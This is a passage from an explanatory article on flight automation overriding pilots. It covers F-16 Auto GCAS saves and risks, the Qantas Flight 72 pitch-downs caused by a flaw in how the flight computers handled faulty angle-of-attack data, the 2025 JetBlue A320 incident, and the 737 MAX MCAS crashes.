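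The third incident, over the Pacific in 2021, did involve a takeover. The F-22 was 4,520 feet above the water, travelling at about 800 mph with its nose 42° down, and it came within 1,730 feet of the surface. At that speed and angle it was losing about 785 feet per second, so the pilot had roughly two more seconds to start the same manoeuvre and still avoid the water. Nobody can know whether he would have noticed the danger in that time.

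An activation of the F-16's system is better evidence that a crash was imminent than an activation of the F-22's, because the F-16's system continuously predicts terrain clearance, while the F-22's uses a fixed minimum altitude set by the pilot.

Some F-16 cases are fairly convincing evidence that Auto GCAS has saved pilots. In January 2020, a pilot fainted over Nevada at 15,800 feet, and the system took over at about 2,600 feet above the ground. That July, another pilot fainted over Nevada at 17,000 feet, and the system took over at about 4,000 feet above the ground. Both woke during the pull-up and helped with the recovery, but the Safety Center concluded that their actions alone would have come too late.

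Fainting in a fighter does not always lead to a crash. The Safety Center reported eight cases of G-LOC in several types of aircraft in fiscal year 2020. Auto GCAS activated only in the two Nevada cases, and nobody was hurt in any of the eight. In December 2025 a Taiwanese F-16 pilot fainted and fell from 20,000 to 6,000 feet before radio calls from another pilot woke him. His aircraft did not have Auto GCAS, according to NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) (roughly, "What is the F-16's life-saving ground collision avoidance system?"). If it had, and the system had recovered the aircraft a few seconds before he woke, the incident might well have been counted as a save.

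### Crashes it cannot prevent, or might cause

The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from controlled flight into terrain. That figure doesn't cover mid-air collisions, the second largest category of F-16 accidents in AFRL data, or aircraft without the system. Taiwan lost an F-16 at sea in January 2026 while waiting for a version that works with its older analogue flight controls. Tests of new software were still under way that October, according to *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026), a report in Taiwan's Liberty Times (自由時報).

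A former F-16 instructor, Huang Yang-te, warned against blaming the January crash on the lack of Auto GCAS. The system takes its data from the mission computer, so it could not have acted if that computer had failed. If the same fault had also misled the pilot, it would have been a common-cause failure.

LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, a contractor report sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration, divide the remaining collisions into three groups. Some are outside what the system can prevent, for example because lowering the landing gear disables it. In others it activates but fails to clear the ground. In the last group there was no danger until the system created it. They combine these into a risk ratio:

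(unpreventable + unresolved + induced collisions) / (collisions without the system).

Suppose an air force would have 20 ground collisions without the system and four with it, of which two are unpreventable, one is unresolved and one is induced. The ratio is 4/20, or 0.2, a large improvement. But the induced collision would kill someone who had been flying safely, and a list of saves would not include it.

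The developers' tests give some reassurance that Auto GCAS prevents collisions when it needs to. By 2010, it had performed 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 flights without a failure, according to Shapiro. If those recoveries were independent and typical of real emergencies, the failure rate is probably below about one in 550. The tests provide much less evidence about rare false takeovers, because 103 flights are few compared with years of routine flying.

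The counts of saves do not show whether a crash has ever followed an activation or a failure to activate. Thuloweit mentions that a test squadron was working on fixes for problems found in the field. In 2018 a member of the Thunderbirds, the US Air Force's display team, died in training after G-LOC. To judge whether such a death is evidence against Auto GCAS, investigators need to know whether the aircraft had the system, whether it was on, and whether there was enough height to recover.

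Comparing accident rates per flying hour between aircraft with and without the system would provide stronger evidence than counting saves. LeClair and colleagues, whose team helped test Auto GCAS on the F-16 and F-35, say that it significantly reduced these accidents in military fighters.

### From fighters to airliners

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) explains that airliners already carry a system that detects possible mid-air collisions, warns the pilots and recommends a manoeuvre. Automatic ground avoidance would go further by taking control of the aircraft, but several of the reasons it works in fighters are weaker in civil aviation.

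One is that certified civil autopilots generally pull less than 2 g, so they have to start a recovery earlier, when a capable pilot may still be about to act. Airliners rarely dive at 45°, which makes the difference smaller than in the calculation above. LeClair and colleagues found in tests with a light aircraft that a system that can choose among several escape paths may need less force than engineers had thought.

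Airliners' low existing accident rate is probably a bigger obstacle. LeClair and colleagues propose that false activations that create a risk of collision should happen at most once in 100,000 flight hours during cruise. They developed this standard for small single-engine aircraft, which historically had about one fatal accident per 10,000 hours in restricted visibility, so there are many deaths to prevent. An airliner fleet that met the same standard could have ten such activations per million flight hours. Pilots would stop most of them before a crash, but civil aviation normally requires that catastrophic avionics failures occur no more than about once in a billion hours.

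It would also be hard to show that a system met even the more lenient standard. Testers would need about 300,000 flight hours without a false activation to be 95% confident that the rate was below one per 100,000 hours. The light-aircraft tests lasted 61.3 hours. The system avoided the terrain in recreations of real accidents, but the tests also revealed critical deficiencies in the software. LeClair and colleagues conclude that flight tests alone are not enough and that developers also need large numbers of randomised simulations.

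Finally, an airliner has two pilots and does not make 9 g turns, so its crew is much less likely to be unable to respond. A predicted collision is therefore weaker evidence that the crew is incapacitated, and a wrong reading or an outdated terrain database is a more plausible explanation. Airliners also approach the ground on every flight to land. Suppressing the system near airports would prevent many false takeovers, but it would also remove protection when pilots have little time to recover from a mistake.

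## Qantas Flight 72: flight computers that acted on one faulty unit

Many airliners have envelope protection, which can overrule the pilots to keep the aircraft within set limits of speed, attitude or angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). If that angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. On 7 October 2008, this kind of protection pushed down the nose of a Qantas Airbus A330 that was cruising normally over the Indian Ocean, injuring at least 119 people.

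### Fly-by-wire and Airbus's control laws

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, electrical signals replace most of the mechanical links between the pilots' controls and the surfaces that steer the aircraft. The pilot moves a sidestick, a computer calculates how far each surface should move, and hydraulic actuators move the surfaces. In 1988 the Airbus A320 became the first civil aircraft whose computers had full authority over the flight controls.

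The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) describes the A330's system in its final report on the accident, *In-flight upset* (2011). Three primary computers and two secondary ones share the work. One primary computer acts as the master and calculates the commands for every surface, and another takes over if the master fails. The computers follow one of three sets of rules, called control laws:

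- In normal law, they limit the angle of attack, the g-load, the pitch and bank angles, and the speed.
- In alternate law, which follows certain failures, some of these protections disappear, including the one against a high angle of attack.
- In direct law, which follows further failures, there is no envelope protection, and the surfaces move in proportion to the pilot's inputs.

The pilots therefore gain authority as the computers lose the systems they need to protect the aircraft. This works only if the computers detect the failure. Flight 72 remained in normal law until its second pitch-down.

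### Hard and soft limits

In normal law, Airbus uses hard limits, which the pilot cannot exceed. Boeing chose soft limits for its first fly-by-wire airliner, the 777. The controls become heavier near a limit, but a pilot who pushes or pulls hard enough can go beyond it. Inagaki and Sheridan's two methods of stopping an unsafe lane change differ in the same way.

A hard limit helps a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead. The pilot can pull the stick all the way back, and the computer will hold the aircraft just short of a stall. With a soft limit, the pilot has to judge how hard to pull, and a frightened pilot may pull too little or too much. The crew of Air France Flight 447 stalled an A330 in alternate law, when this protection was missing.

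Soft limits are better when exceeding the limit is the only way to survive. The usual g-limit for an airliner is 2.5 g, but its structure must withstand 1.5 times that load without breaking. An airliner diving at 20° and 200 m/s loses about 160 m in a 2.5 g recovery and about 97 m at 3.5 g, according to the pull-up formula used for Auto GCAS. A pilot 120 m above the ground would therefore need to exceed the limit to avoid a crash, even if that damaged the aircraft.

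A soft limit also lets the pilot override the computer when its data is false, as it was on Flight 72. But like the Auto GCAS override, it lets a mistaken pilot defeat a correct protection.

### Two pitch-downs in three minutes

Flight 72 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet in clear weather, with 303 passengers and 12 crew. The aircraft had three air data inertial reference units (air data units). Each measured speed, altitude and angle of attack, and sent the readings to all three primary computers.

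At 12:40 local time, unit 1 began sending brief false values, known as spikes. The autopilot disconnected two seconds later, and the captain, Kevin Sullivan, began flying by hand. Over the next two minutes the crew heard at least ten stall warnings and seven overspeed warnings. The speed and altitude on Sullivan's display were fluctuating, so he flew by the other instruments, which were steady.

The crew had found a reliable source of data for themselves, but they could not tell that the flight computers were at risk. The warning about unit 1 concerned its inertial half, which tracks the aircraft's motion, and the unit was still labelling most of its air data, including the false values, as valid.

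Just over two minutes after the spikes began, the nose dropped abruptly to 8.4° below the horizon. The recorded vertical acceleration reached −0.8 g, and the ATSB estimates it was stronger at the back of the cabin. Almost everyone not strapped in hit the ceiling. The aircraft lost about 150 feet before it began to respond to Sullivan's controls, and 690 feet in all before it climbed back to its assigned altitude.

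A second, weaker pitch-down followed less than three minutes after the first, and the aircraft lost another 400 feet. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed about 50 minutes after the trouble began. Twelve of the injured were seriously hurt. At least 60 passengers had been sitting with their seat belts unfastened.

Captain Sullivan pulled back on the sidestick within about a second of the first pitch-down, but this had no effect at first. Airbus's simulations indicate that the protections blocked his inputs for about 1.8 seconds, and for about 2.8 seconds during the second pitch-down. The aircraft then responded normally, and he recovered the lost height. His inputs were essential to the recovery, but the nose-down command ended only when the false angle-of-attack value in the computers had fallen far enough.

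Sullivan later recalled pulling the stick fully back and then releasing it, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Beast in the machine*, but the flight recorder shows moderate inputs. Pulling fully back would not have changed the outcome, because no stick input could raise the nose during those 1.8 seconds.

Airbus told Flight Safety Australia that it is committed to ensuring that the flight crew has ultimate control. But the computers briefly had what Tessier and Dehais call a control guarantee over the elevators, the tail surfaces that pitch the aircraft up or down.

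A soft limit would probably have reduced the injuries but not prevented them all. The elevators deflected furthest about one second after the pitch-down began, and the acceleration reached its minimum about a second later. Even a pilot who reacted as quickly as Sullivan would have had very little time to counter the movement before people left their seats.

### How the false angle got through

The computers checked the three angle-of-attack values 25 times a second. They handled lasting faults by rejecting a unit's air data for the rest of the flight if its value differed from the middle one by more than a set amount for over a second.

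The computers had a separate rule for brief faults. They normally used the average of units 1 and 2 and limited how fast that average could change. If either unit's reading strayed too far from the middle value, the computers ignored both units and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. They then accepted the current average of the two units once, without comparing it with unit 3 or limiting the size of the jump.

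That unchecked moment was safe in the cases the designers had considered. A single spike would be over by then. If a fault persisted, the computers would reject the unit after one second, 0.2 seconds before the hold ended, and average the readings from the other two. But two spikes, each shorter than a second, could get past both rules if the later one was present when the hold ended.

The table shows the sequence that Airbus used to reproduce the first pitch-down, with rounded values.

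| Moment | Unit 1 | Units 2 and 3 | Angle the computers used |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Before the first spike | 2° | 2° | 2° (average of units 1 and 2) |
| First spike begins | 51° | 2° | 2° (held) |
| First spike ends | 2° | 2° | 2° (still held) |
| 1.2 s after the first spike began, during a second spike | 51° | 2° | 26° (average of units 1 and 2) |
| After the second spike | 2° | 2° | Falls gradually from 26° |

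An A330 typically cruises at an angle of attack of 2° to 3°, so a value of 26° looked like a deep stall. The protection against a high angle of attack added 4° of nose-down elevator, and another function, which counters a tendency to pitch up at high speed, added 6°. The simulation matched the recorded movement if the second spike lasted about 0.4 seconds beyond the end of the hold.

The safeguards made this worse in two ways. The limit on the rate of change did not apply when the angle jumped to 26°, but it did apply afterwards, so the false value fell slowly and kept the nose-down command active after the spike had ended. Averaging Unit 1's reading of 51° with a correct 2° also kept the value below 30°, the threshold above which the computers would have switched to alternate law and removed the high-angle protection.

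### Why three units were not enough

If the computers had used the middle of the three values at the end of the hold, they would have chosen 2° and the aircraft would not have pitched down. They used the middle value for most other measurements, but not for angle of attack, because sensor 1 was on the left of the fuselage while sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right. When the aircraft flew slightly sideways, both right-hand sensors could be wrong in the same way, and the middle value would then come from one of them.

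Airbus had originally planned to reuse the A320's algorithm for the A330 and its four-engine sister, the A340. But on a test flight in December 1991, the two sensors on one side were temporarily wrong, and the computers rejected the correct one. Airbus then redesigned the algorithm and introduced the 1.2-second hold. The new design handled two sensors that were wrong together, but it could still fail if one sensor was wrong twice. The 737 MAX's software used only one sensor at a time. The A330's computers had three, but at the critical moment they gave half the weight to the faulty one and none to the third.

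Having several computers did not help either. Each had two channels, programmed by different teams, that performed the same calculation and compared results. This can catch a programming mistake by one team, but both teams had worked from the same faulty specification. All three primary computers also received the same data from unit 1, so the faulty algorithm could cause a common-cause failure, in which the same input triggers the same flaw in each computer.

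The computers detected a problem during the first pitch-down. Their two channels read the data at slightly different times and briefly calculated different elevator positions, so the first primary computer gave up control of the elevators and its role as master. But the computers that replaced it used the same algorithm, and the second pitch-down followed. After more faults of this kind, the system switched to alternate law.

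Airbus had foreseen this outcome in its safety assessment, which listed a nose-down command "that cannot be counteracted by the crew" and classified it as hazardous. The only cause identified in the assessment was two air data units giving false angles at once, which Airbus calculated would happen less than once in a billion flight hours. The supplier's analysis of how a unit could fail did not include the failure on this flight, in which one unit repeatedly sent spikes that it had labelled as valid.

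Airbus knew that spikes occurred on many flights, but in its experience there were very few on any one flight. The number per flight matters because the risk grows with each hold. Suppose a faulty unit sends false values 2% of the time, at random. Each hold then has a 2% chance of ending during a spike, so one hold is unlikely to cause trouble. Over 50 holds, the chance that at least one ends during a spike is about 64%. Flight 72's recorder captured dozens of false angles even though it sampled only once a second, and the computers blocked nearly all of them.

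### How rare it was, and what Airbus changed

Flight 72 was the only known case in which this flaw caused a pitch-down in more than 28 million flight hours on A330s and A340s. Certification rules allowed a hazardous failure no more than about once in 10 million hours, so the ATSB concluded that the rate was acceptable. The rate was harder to reconcile with Airbus's own target of less than one in a billion hours, because a design that met that target would have had under a 3% chance of even one case in 28 million hours.

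The consequences would probably not have been worse at low altitude. Below 500 feet, the high-angle protection waited two seconds before acting, and the computers would have rejected the unit if a false value had lasted that long. The other function worked only at high speed with the landing gear and flaps retracted. In simulations just above 500 feet at normal approach speeds, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet even when the pilots did nothing. These restrictions limited the harm from a false takeover without depending on the computers to detect it.

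Eight days after the accident, Airbus told A330 crews to switch off both the air data and inertial halves of a unit if the inertial half failed. In December 2008, a unit on another Qantas A330 developed the same fault. The crew switched off its air data half after 28 seconds, and the aircraft did not pitch down. This is only weak evidence that the procedure worked, because in 2006 a crew had left a unit with the same fault on for 30 minutes and their aircraft did not pitch down either.

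Airbus then changed the software. The new algorithm still averages units 1 and 2 but has no 1.2-second hold (ATSB, 2011). It also checks whether each unit's angle is oscillating and rejects a suspect unit for the rest of the flight. Qantas's A330s had the first version by November 2009, and European regulators certified later versions for all but one A330 and A340 model in 2011.

This fixed the known flaw, but nobody established why the unit failed. Its processor had probably labelled the value of one measurement as another, so that an altitude, for example, could be read as an angle of attack. Investigators found software bugs, faulty hardware and radio interference all unlikely causes. A high-energy particle from the atmosphere could have disturbed a chip, but there was not enough evidence to determine whether one had.

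### The A320 pitch-down of October 2025

Radiation came up again after JetBlue Flight 1230, an A320 flying from Cancún to Newark, pitched down on 30 October 2025. The aircraft lost about 100 feet while cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. These details come from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), whose account appears on NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website.

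JetBlue reported a fault in the aircraft's second elevator and aileron computer (ELAC), one of the computers that control pitch and roll, and replaced it, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*. The autopilot stayed on throughout the incident. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reported in a short preliminary notice, *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, that the aircraft pitched down for four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and that this "likely" happened during a switchover between ELACs.

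Airbus's preliminary assessment found a concern with the design of the ELAC software, which the NTSB describes as a possible contributing factor. On 28 November Airbus issued an alert to airlines, and European and American regulators made its instructions mandatory the same day. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports that affected aircraft worldwide were grounded and airlines upgraded their flight computers. Airbus said intense solar radiation could corrupt data the computers used.

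It is less clear whether radiation caused the JetBlue incident. *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026) had reposted the NTSB's account by late January 2026. That account does not mention radiation and describes the investigation as ongoing. Three passengers are suing JetBlue, Airbus and Thales, which made the ELACs. They allege that JetBlue already knew of problems with these computers, and their lawyers point out that the French notice mentions a switchover instead of radiation. Both explanations could be true, since data corrupted by radiation could have caused the fault that led to a switchover.

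Both incidents involved an uncommanded pitch-down in cruise and a suspected or proven weakness in flight-control software, but the mechanisms look different. On Flight 72, working computers acted on false data from a separate unit, while in the JetBlue case the suspected fault is in a flight-control computer. The A320 also never had the 1.2-second hold, and neither the NTSB's account nor the BEA's notice mentions a false angle of attack or envelope protection.

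If investigators confirm the switchover, the JetBlue incident will more closely resemble late switching in a Simplex design. A backup computer can take over correctly but too late to prevent injuries if the failing computer has already moved the elevators.

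## The Boeing 737 MAX: automation that kept reversing its pilots

On Qantas Flight 72, each false nose-down command lasted a few seconds, and the pilots then recovered the aircraft. The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic function that could repeat such a command for as long as a sensor was wrong, even after the pilots had corrected the last one. This function played a central part in the crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 on 10 March 2019, which killed all 346 people on board. Flightradar24's *Ethiopian 302 final report* recounts that regulators then grounded the 737 MAX worldwide for 20 months.

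### What MCAS was for

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than its predecessor had and redesigned their housings. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), these changes tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack was already high. Boeing adjusted the aerodynamics and added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically lowered the nose in those conditions. Boeing first intended MCAS for fairly high speeds and later extended it to low speeds.

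MCAS worked by changing the aircraft's trim. An airliner has a small horizontal wing at the tail, the stabiliser, with the elevators hinged to its rear edge. Pilots move the elevators by pulling or pushing the control column. They also tilt the whole stabiliser, which they call trimming, so that the aircraft holds its attitude without constant pressure on the column. They normally trim with electric switches on the control wheel. If the stabiliser is too far out of position, the elevators cannot compensate.

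MCAS acted only when the pilots were flying by hand, the flaps were fully retracted, and the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold that depended on speed. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS could act on a high reading from one without comparing it with the other.

Each activation tilted the stabiliser further nose-down, regardless of its current position. On the Ethiopian flight, the first activation moved it about 2.4°, at 0.27° per second for 9 seconds. MCAS was supposed to reverse the movement once the angle of attack fell below the threshold, but a faulty sensor could keep the reading high indefinitely.

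The pilots could stop or reverse the stabiliser's movement at any time by pressing their trim switches. Five seconds after they let go, MCAS repeated the command if the measured angle of attack was still too high. In Tessier and Dehais's terms, the pilots and MCAS both had pre-emptability over the stabiliser, so each could repeatedly take control of it from the other.

An automatic brake checks what the driver is doing, but MCAS had no equivalent check on the pilots. When they trimmed nose-up, that was good evidence that they disagreed with its last command, but the software used the release of their trim switch only to reset itself for the next command.

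### How small shortfalls add up

Suppose each activation moves the stabiliser 2.5° nose-down and the pilots respond each time by moving it 2.0° nose-up. These figures are illustrative and do not come from either accident.

| Cycle | Out of trim after MCAS acts | Out of trim after the pilots respond |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2.5° | 0.5° |
| 2 | 3.0° | 1.0° |
| 3 | 3.5° | 1.5° |
| 4 | 4.0° | 2.0° |
| 5 | 4.5° | 2.5° |

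After five cycles the pilots have removed 80% of the trim MCAS added, but the aircraft is still 2.5° out of trim, the same as after a single MCAS activation with no correction. A sixth activation would take it to 5.0°. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2020) confirms in its *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* that repeated commands could leave the stabiliser so far out of position that the crew could not counter it with the elevators alone.

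Pressing the trim switches briefly could be worse than not pressing them, because MCAS reset only after someone used them. A pilot who only pulled on the column would have faced a single activation. Pressing the switches for half a second would have gained the pilot a fraction of a degree of trim, and MCAS would then have issued another full command.

MCAS also moved the stabiliser faster than the pilots could, at a trim rate otherwise used only with the flaps extended. On the Ethiopian flight, the captain needed 9 seconds of nose-up trim to undo about 7 seconds of nose-down trim by MCAS.

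### The Lion Air flights

On 28 October 2018, after a series of warnings about airspeed and altitude, a Lion Air engineer replaced an angle-of-attack sensor on one of the airline's 737 MAXs. On the aircraft's last flight before the accident, the left sensor read about 20° higher than the right. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started as the aircraft lifted its nose for take-off and continued for the whole flight. The left airspeed and altitude readings were also too low.

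MCAS trimmed the aircraft nose-down for 10 seconds once the flaps were up. The crew trimmed back, and this happened several times before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain then disconnected the electric trim with the two cutout switches between the pilots' seats. When he reconnected it, the problem returned almost immediately, so he disconnected it again. The pilots trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely.

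Flight 610 took off the next day with a different crew and the same 20° error. After the first two activations the pilots extended the flaps for almost two minutes. This was another way to stop MCAS, which could not act with the flaps out, but the pilots probably did not know this. Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed, a decision that Indonesian investigators later criticised, according to AirlineRatings.

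After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS activated more than 20 times in the next six minutes. The crew countered each activation with nose-up trim, but the last few corrections were too small, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

### Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302

The Ethiopian crew did use the cutout switches. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) gives a timeline from the flight recorders. Just after lift-off, the left sensor jumped to 74.5° while the right one showed about 15°. The stick shaker started, and the left airspeed and altitude readings began to fall below those on the right.

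Other automatic functions acted on the false angle before MCAS did. The captain engaged the autopilot on his third attempt. A computer had used the false angle to calculate a minimum safe speed higher than the displayed speed, so the autopilot lowered the nose to gain speed. The autopilot disconnected after 32 seconds because the aircraft was no longer climbing as commanded. The flaps finished retracting a few seconds later, and MCAS activated.

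The table shows what happened to the stabiliser from then on. The stabiliser was at 5.6 units at takeoff. One unit is about one degree, and zero is the nose-down limit.

| Time since first activation | Event | Stabiliser position (units) |
|---|---|---:|
| 0–9 s | MCAS trims nose-down while the captain pulls back | 4.6 to 2.1 |
| 14 s | The captain trims nose-up for about 2 s | 2.3 |
| 22 s | MCAS acts again until the captain interrupts it | about 0.5 (calculated) |
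| 28–37 s | The captain trims nose-up | 2.3 |
| 38 s | The crew use the cutout switches | 2.3 |
| 43 s | A third MCAS command has no effect | 2.3 |
| 3 min 11 s | Electric trim is on again; two brief nose-up inputs | 2.3 |
| 3 min 21 s | MCAS acts for about 5 s | 2.3 to 1.0 |

The cutout switches stopped MCAS, but the stabiliser was still about 2.3° further nose-down than before MCAS first activated. MCAS and the pilots' trim switches used the same electric motor, and the cutout disconnected both. The pilots could then trim only by turning a wheel beside their seats by hand. A switch that disconnected only the computer would have left them with electric trim.

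They therefore had to hold the nose up by force. For two and a half minutes they pulled with an average force of 94 pounds, about what it takes to lift 43 kg. The nose rose when both pilots pulled and sank when only one did. The first officer tried the trim wheel and told the captain it was not working.

The wheel was probably too hard to turn because of the aircraft's speed. Air loads on the tail grow with the square of speed, so they are nearly twice as large at 340 knots as at 250. The engines had stayed near take-off power, and the aircraft exceeded its 340-knot limit, reaching more than 360. The same sensor error contributed to the high speed by making the left and right airspeed readings disagree so much that the flight management computer stopped sending valid commands to the automatic throttle. The crew received no explicit alert that the commands had stopped.

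Just over three minutes after the first activation, the captain said that the pitch was not enough, then said "put them up". The cockpit recorder picked up a click that sounded like the cutout switches. The crew now had electric trim again, but they used it only twice, briefly. MCAS activated again about five seconds later. Within 3.5 seconds the nose fell from just above the horizon to nearly 8° below it, and the aircraft hit the ground about 20 seconds after that, killing all 157 people on board.

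Two earlier opportunities to trim might have saved the flight. Before the cutout, roughly ten more seconds of nose-up trim at the rate of the captain's second correction would have brought the stabiliser close to its original position. When the crew restored the power, they could also have held the trim switches down, since MCAS could not move the stabiliser while the switches were held. It is unclear why they stopped trimming either time. The captain's longest input ended as the ground-proximity warning disappeared, so he may have thought he had fixed the problem.

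### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Before certification, Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS activated when it shouldn't. It classified this as a "major" hazard in normal flight, which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The classification determines how thoroughly a manufacturer must protect against a failure, and Boeing's choice depended on how pilots would respond.

According to the NTSB, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted command and could counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately trim away any heavy force on the column and, if the stabiliser kept moving, would recognise a "runaway stabiliser" and follow the memorised procedure for it. Boeing used the same assumptions for all its aircraft, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance.

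The guidance that Boeing followed also allowed pilots three seconds to respond, in which time MCAS would move the stabiliser only about 0.8°. The Ethiopian captain first trimmed about 14 seconds after the activation began, when MCAS had already finished the full movement. He had been pulling against the force on the column throughout, but had not yet corrected the stabiliser movement that caused it.

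Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser at the speed and for the length of time that MCAS would. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning and the nose dropping, and feel the column getting heavier. But Boeing did not simulate the false sensor reading that might cause this, so the test left out the stick shaker and the warnings that the two sides' airspeeds and altitudes disagreed. All of these occurred on the three real flights.

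These alarms made the problem much harder to identify because they pointed to different causes. On the Ethiopian flight, the stick shaker warned that the aircraft was close to a stall, which pilots correct by lowering the nose, but the ground-proximity warning "don't sink" called for raising it. Later an overspeed warning sounded while the stick shaker was still indicating that the aircraft was too slow. A caution light for the sensor's anti-ice system also came on, and the crew were still discussing what it meant three minutes into the emergency.

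The NTSB reviewed research in which competing alarms could exceed people's mental capacity and narrow their attention, so that they responded late or dealt with the wrong problem first. It concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for this. When Boeing revised MCAS for low speeds in 2016, it reassessed the hazard in a simulator and kept the same classification.

The predicted crash rate depends heavily on how pilots are assumed to respond. Suppose that sensor faults cause one false activation per million flight hours. If one crew in 1,000 then loses control, there will be one crash per billion hours, about what regulators accept for a catastrophic failure. If two crews in three lose control, there will be one crash per 1.5 million hours. Two of the three crews described here did lose control, but three flights are far too few to estimate the true proportion, and investigators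 studied the one safe flight only because the same aircraft crashed the next day.

### Was the standard procedure enough?

Some pilots think the focus on Boeing's design has obscured a failure of training. Code7700's *Case Study Lion Air 610*, written by a pilot, makes this argument. The runaway stabiliser procedure required crews to hold the column firmly, disengage the autopilot and automatic throttle, use the cutout switches, and trim by hand. It did not require them to know that MCAS existed or why the stabiliser was moving.

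The Lion Air flight before the accident is the best evidence for this view. Its crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty reading and the same lack of information about MCAS, and they solved the problem with the cutout switches. The pilots of Flight 610 countered more than 20 activations, so they had several minutes in which they could have used the switches too.

But even the successful crew did not respond as Boeing had assumed, because MCAS activated several times before they recognised the pattern. MCAS did not resemble a typical runaway, because the stabiliser stopped moving by itself after about 10 seconds and the pilots' trim switches worked. A trim wheel turning by itself was not clearly abnormal either, because the 737 has a separate speed trim function that moves the stabiliser automatically during manual flight.

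The Ethiopian flight is harder to reconcile with the claim that the procedure was sufficient. On 7 November 2018, the FAA had ordered airlines to tell crews about the repeated nose-down trim and instruct them to use the cutout switches and leave them in the cutout position for the rest of the flight. Ethiopian Airlines had recorded the change. The first officer suggested the cutout about 35 seconds after the first activation, and the crew used it almost at once.

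The pilots departed from the instructions by switching the trim back on, and they did not reduce power. Both mistakes mattered, but they made the first after more than two minutes of pulling with all their strength, when the manual trim that the procedure relied on had not worked. The procedure could prevent further activations but could not undo the earlier ones, and it disabled the pilots' easiest way of undoing them. It was probably enough for a crew that acted early or restored the trim first.

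The NTSB found that none of the three crews had responded as the certification assumed. It did not claim that the pilots had done everything right, but noted that experts generally expect aircraft designs to limit the consequences of human error. This is a stronger criticism of the design than showing that an ideal crew would have crashed, because the hazard classification depended on nearly every crew responding well.

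### What the final reports blamed

Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee named nine contributing factors in its final report on Flight 610. They included MCAS's design, insufficient American oversight, poor coordination between the pilots, and maintenance errors, according to AIN's *Lion Air Crash Report Cites Failures* (2019). The committee found that Boeing's assumptions about the crew's response were wrong and did not fit the "major" classification once MCAS could activate repeatedly.

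The false reading came from a replacement sensor that had been miscalibrated during an earlier repair. The sensor was second-hand and came from a repair shop in Florida, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019). A correct installation test would have revealed the error, but the maintenance records did not include one. The engineer produced photographs as proof that he had done the test, but investigators suspected that they showed a different aircraft. Thirty-one pages were also missing from that month's maintenance logs.

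The airline then missed another chance to catch the problem. After the previous flight, the captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude warnings, but the aircraft's log did not record that the stick shaker had operated continuously or that the crew had used the runaway stabiliser procedure. According to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*, the Indonesian report lists this omission as a contributing factor. An entry about the cutout switches might have given the next crew the solution.

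Jeffrey Guzzetti, a former head of the FAA's accident investigation division, said the report confirmed that Boeing had failed to ensure a safe design and that the FAA had failed to catch it (*Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash*, Los Angeles Times, 2019).

The Ethiopian report put much less emphasis on the crew. It gave the probable cause as repeated nose-down commands from MCAS due to a false angle-of-attack reading, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. Aviation Week's *French, U.S. Investigators* summarises the report's ten contributing factors, which concern the design of MCAS and Boeing's assumptions about pilots, and include a criticism of Boeing's answers to questions after the Lion Air crash. The article adds that the French and American investigators broadly agreed about the role of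 MCAS.

They disagreed about the pilots. According to AirlineRatings' *French Crash Investigator Slams Ethiopian 737 MAX Report*, France's BEA wanted the Ethiopian report to include five more crew-related factors, among them the failure to follow the stall-recovery procedure when the stick shaker started. The BEA focused on what the crew did before MCAS first activated, when they tried three times to engage the autopilot during a stall warning.

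The crew's experience may also have played a part. The captain had 8,122 flying hours, including 103 on the 737 MAX, but the first officer had only 361 total hours. Leaving these issues out of the list of causes makes it harder to learn from them. Including them would not weaken the case against the design, because airlines will always have some inexperienced pilots.

The reports also differ on why the sensors failed. Flight 302's aircraft was less than four months old, and the Ethiopian investigators, as quoted by AirInsight, blamed a production defect. They cited altitude and vertical-speed readings that had fluctuated since December 2018. A bird strike could not explain those earlier faults, as they argued, but it could still have broken the sensor on the day of the accident. The sensor gave normal readings during the take-off roll and then jumped to 74.5° in about a second, and mechanics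 had reported no recurrence of the earlier fluctuations after their repairs.

### The redesign

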